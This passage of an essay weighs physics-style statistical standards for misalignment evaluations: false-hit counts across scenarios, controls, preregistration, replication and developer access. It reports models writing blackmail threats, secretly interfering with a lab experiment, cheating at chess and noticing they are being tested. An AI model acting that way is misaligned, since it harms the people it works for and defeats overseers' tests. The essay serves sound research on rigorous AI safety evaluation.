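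| Proposal | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | State the kind of claim and match the evidence to it | Published recommendation |
| Navaie | Follow eight principles for documenting and checking claims | Published, with further validation planned |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | List safety claims and disclose the evidence, in confidence if necessary | Proposed to NeurIPS |
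| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Report tests in a standard way | Published standard for other dangers |

None of these appears to have become a binding rule for claims about misalignment. The requirements below are partly inferences from physics, and nobody has adopted them as a standard for AI.

### Counting the scenarios that testers tried

Suppose a tester writes 200 versions of a scenario and compares a model with a control in each. The tester counts a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large 1% of the time. If the model is really no different from the control, and the versions are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

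1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The tester should expect about two false hits. A reader who sees only the most dramatic scenario cannot allow for this, so the tester needs to report how many versions they tried. To keep the overall chance of a false hit near 1%, each version would need a p-value of about 1 in 20,000, or almost four sigma. In practice, many versions will be similar, so the correction will be smaller, as it is for neighbouring masses in a search for a new particle.

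Rerunning the scenarios that produced hits is simpler. A false hit has only a 1% chance of passing the same test with fresh runs, so out of two false hits, about 0.02 would pass again on average. The 750 GeV excess was ruled out in the same way when it failed to reappear in the 2016 collision data.

The number of trials matters much less for a claim that a behaviour can occur. If a model writes a detailed blackmail threat in one scenario out of 200, the other 199 do not make the threat a fluke. The exception is behaviour that might be an ordinary mistake. In a study of models that cheated at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which Summerfield and colleagues note could simply have been bad moves. A wider search strengthens a claim of safety, because finding no misbehaviour in 200 varied scenarios is more reassuring than finding none in one.

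New runs of a hand-picked scenario do not show how often models misbehave in general. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to Anthropic's blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for situations in which models behaved badly. In one, a model working at a fictional AI laboratory objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with it in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models did not do so in any of their 200 combined runs.

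Lynch and colleagues advise against using these results to rank the models. They had refined the scenario using a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have triggered failures in the others. The samples were also small. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Baselines and negative controls

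Physicists compare a signal with the background they expect, whereas many studies of AI models compare behaviour with perfection. Summerfield and colleagues object that models make random errors, so they will inevitably fall short of perfect behaviour at times. A better baseline is the same model without the suspected cause. Betley and colleagues, for example, compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code.

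Negative controls, cases in which a test should find nothing, are also useful. Gupta and colleagues used them to test two "probes", simple programs meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. They gave the probes honest material that looked deceptive, such as sarcasm or the translation of someone else's lie, and the probes often classified it as deception.

Agreement between judges is a weaker check, because judges can agree on their answers to a flawed question. One widely used set of deception tests had a reported 97% agreement with human scorers, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the correct answer needed to decide whether the model had lied.

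Such problems also occur outside research on misalignment. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that their creators often failed to define what they were measuring and rarely used statistical tests.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration is the closest equivalent to a blind analysis. Researchers publish their questions, scoring rules and planned comparisons before they run the experiment, so they cannot quietly choose the most favourable version afterwards. The gap between 20% and 6% in the study of emergent misalignment shows how much that choice can matter. Readers can see the gap only because the study registered part of its analysis, which Summerfield and colleagues praised it for doing.

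*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". It lists 29 choices an analyst has to make in one kind of safety study, and finds that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent effect or reverse it. With only two options for each choice, there would be more than 500 million possible analyses.

According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues did not require preregistration at that time. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require preregistration, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested.

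A strict preregistration requirement would suit some work badly, because researchers exploring a new model cannot list every strange behaviour in advance, and urgent warnings should not be delayed. Researchers could publish such findings as preliminary, then preregister a test of the specific behaviour. This resembles the proposal for machine learning searches in physics, in which a three-sigma anomaly leads to a separate search in new data. Neither preregistration nor blinding catches a faulty instrument, such as a judge that scores answers incorrectly.

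### Replication and access

Navaie examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. Emergent misalignment, which has been independently replicated, is therefore probably an exception. Replication helped establish where the effect occurs, as later teams confirmed it in GPT-4o but found that most open models did not show it consistently.

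Replication is much harder when only the developer has the model. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiments on gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Their most striking result, the difference between 87% and 9%, came from an unreleased version of o3, so nobody can repeat it without OpenAI's help. An outside organisation, Apollo Research, took part in the original work. This is better than an entirely internal study, but it is not a replication.

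Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. Researchers would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If publishing it were dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If that were also impossible, they could still describe the result, but not use it to claim that a model was safe enough to release.

Another solution is to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. They could test unreleased versions, examine the training data and read records that the company would never publish. They would learn more, and their check would be more independent, if they also wrote their own scenarios and chose their own judge. Rerunning the company's scenarios with the company's judge could repeat its errors, just as OPERA's short-pulse test repeated the measurement with the same faulty clock. Evaluators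 also need the right to publish enough evidence for others to assess their conclusions, and METR's work with Anthropic shows how much a company may still redact.

### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

Physicists can often calculate how many background events to expect, but nobody can calculate how often a well-aligned model should give a harmful answer, so testers have to measure that baseline with controls and may disagree about which control is right. Navaie concludes that alignment research lacks the base rates, clearly defined failures and stable conditions that a numerical threshold would need.

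A five-sigma rule would probably be too easy to satisfy. Testers can often run a model hundreds of times at little cost, and Højmark and colleagues passed 30 sigma with about 600 tests. The rule would guard against chance results, which are seldom the main worry, but not against a misleading scenario or an unreliable judge.

Unlike particles, AI models may also recognise that they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a small difference. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise reports that models acted about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in real use, but it also reports that the methods for detecting such beliefs were unreliable. Claude Opus 4's behaviour in the blackmail scenario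 suggests that these beliefs can make a difference, so neither pattern is safe to assume.

Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic, or by changing a model's beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt, as Højmark and colleagues did. When they told models directly about a grader's preference, some models treated the information as a trap. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it didn't.

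Developers also replace their models quickly. DAMA's critics had more than 25 years to examine its claim, but none of the five models whose blackmail rates Fortune reported in June 2025 was among those Lynch and colleagues tested a year later. By then, Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original scenario. A slow replication may therefore describe a model that few people still use. Claims about training methods stay relevant longer, which is one reason emergent misalignment has been easier to study than the motives of a particular model. Developers could help by keeping old versions available to researchers.

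Finally, the companies that make AI models often run the tests, choose what to publish and profit from the results. Physicists want discoveries too, but CMS had no product whose sales depended on finding the Higgs boson. The bias can go in either direction, since a company may want to reassure customers about its own model or draw attention to a rival's faults. The blackmail study and its follow-up both compared Anthropic's models with its competitors'. Publishing all the transcripts, as Lynch and colleagues did for the laboratory scenario, lets outsiders check the scoring but doesn't show them the scenarios that the testers tried and abandoned. A useful standard would also require a record of those.
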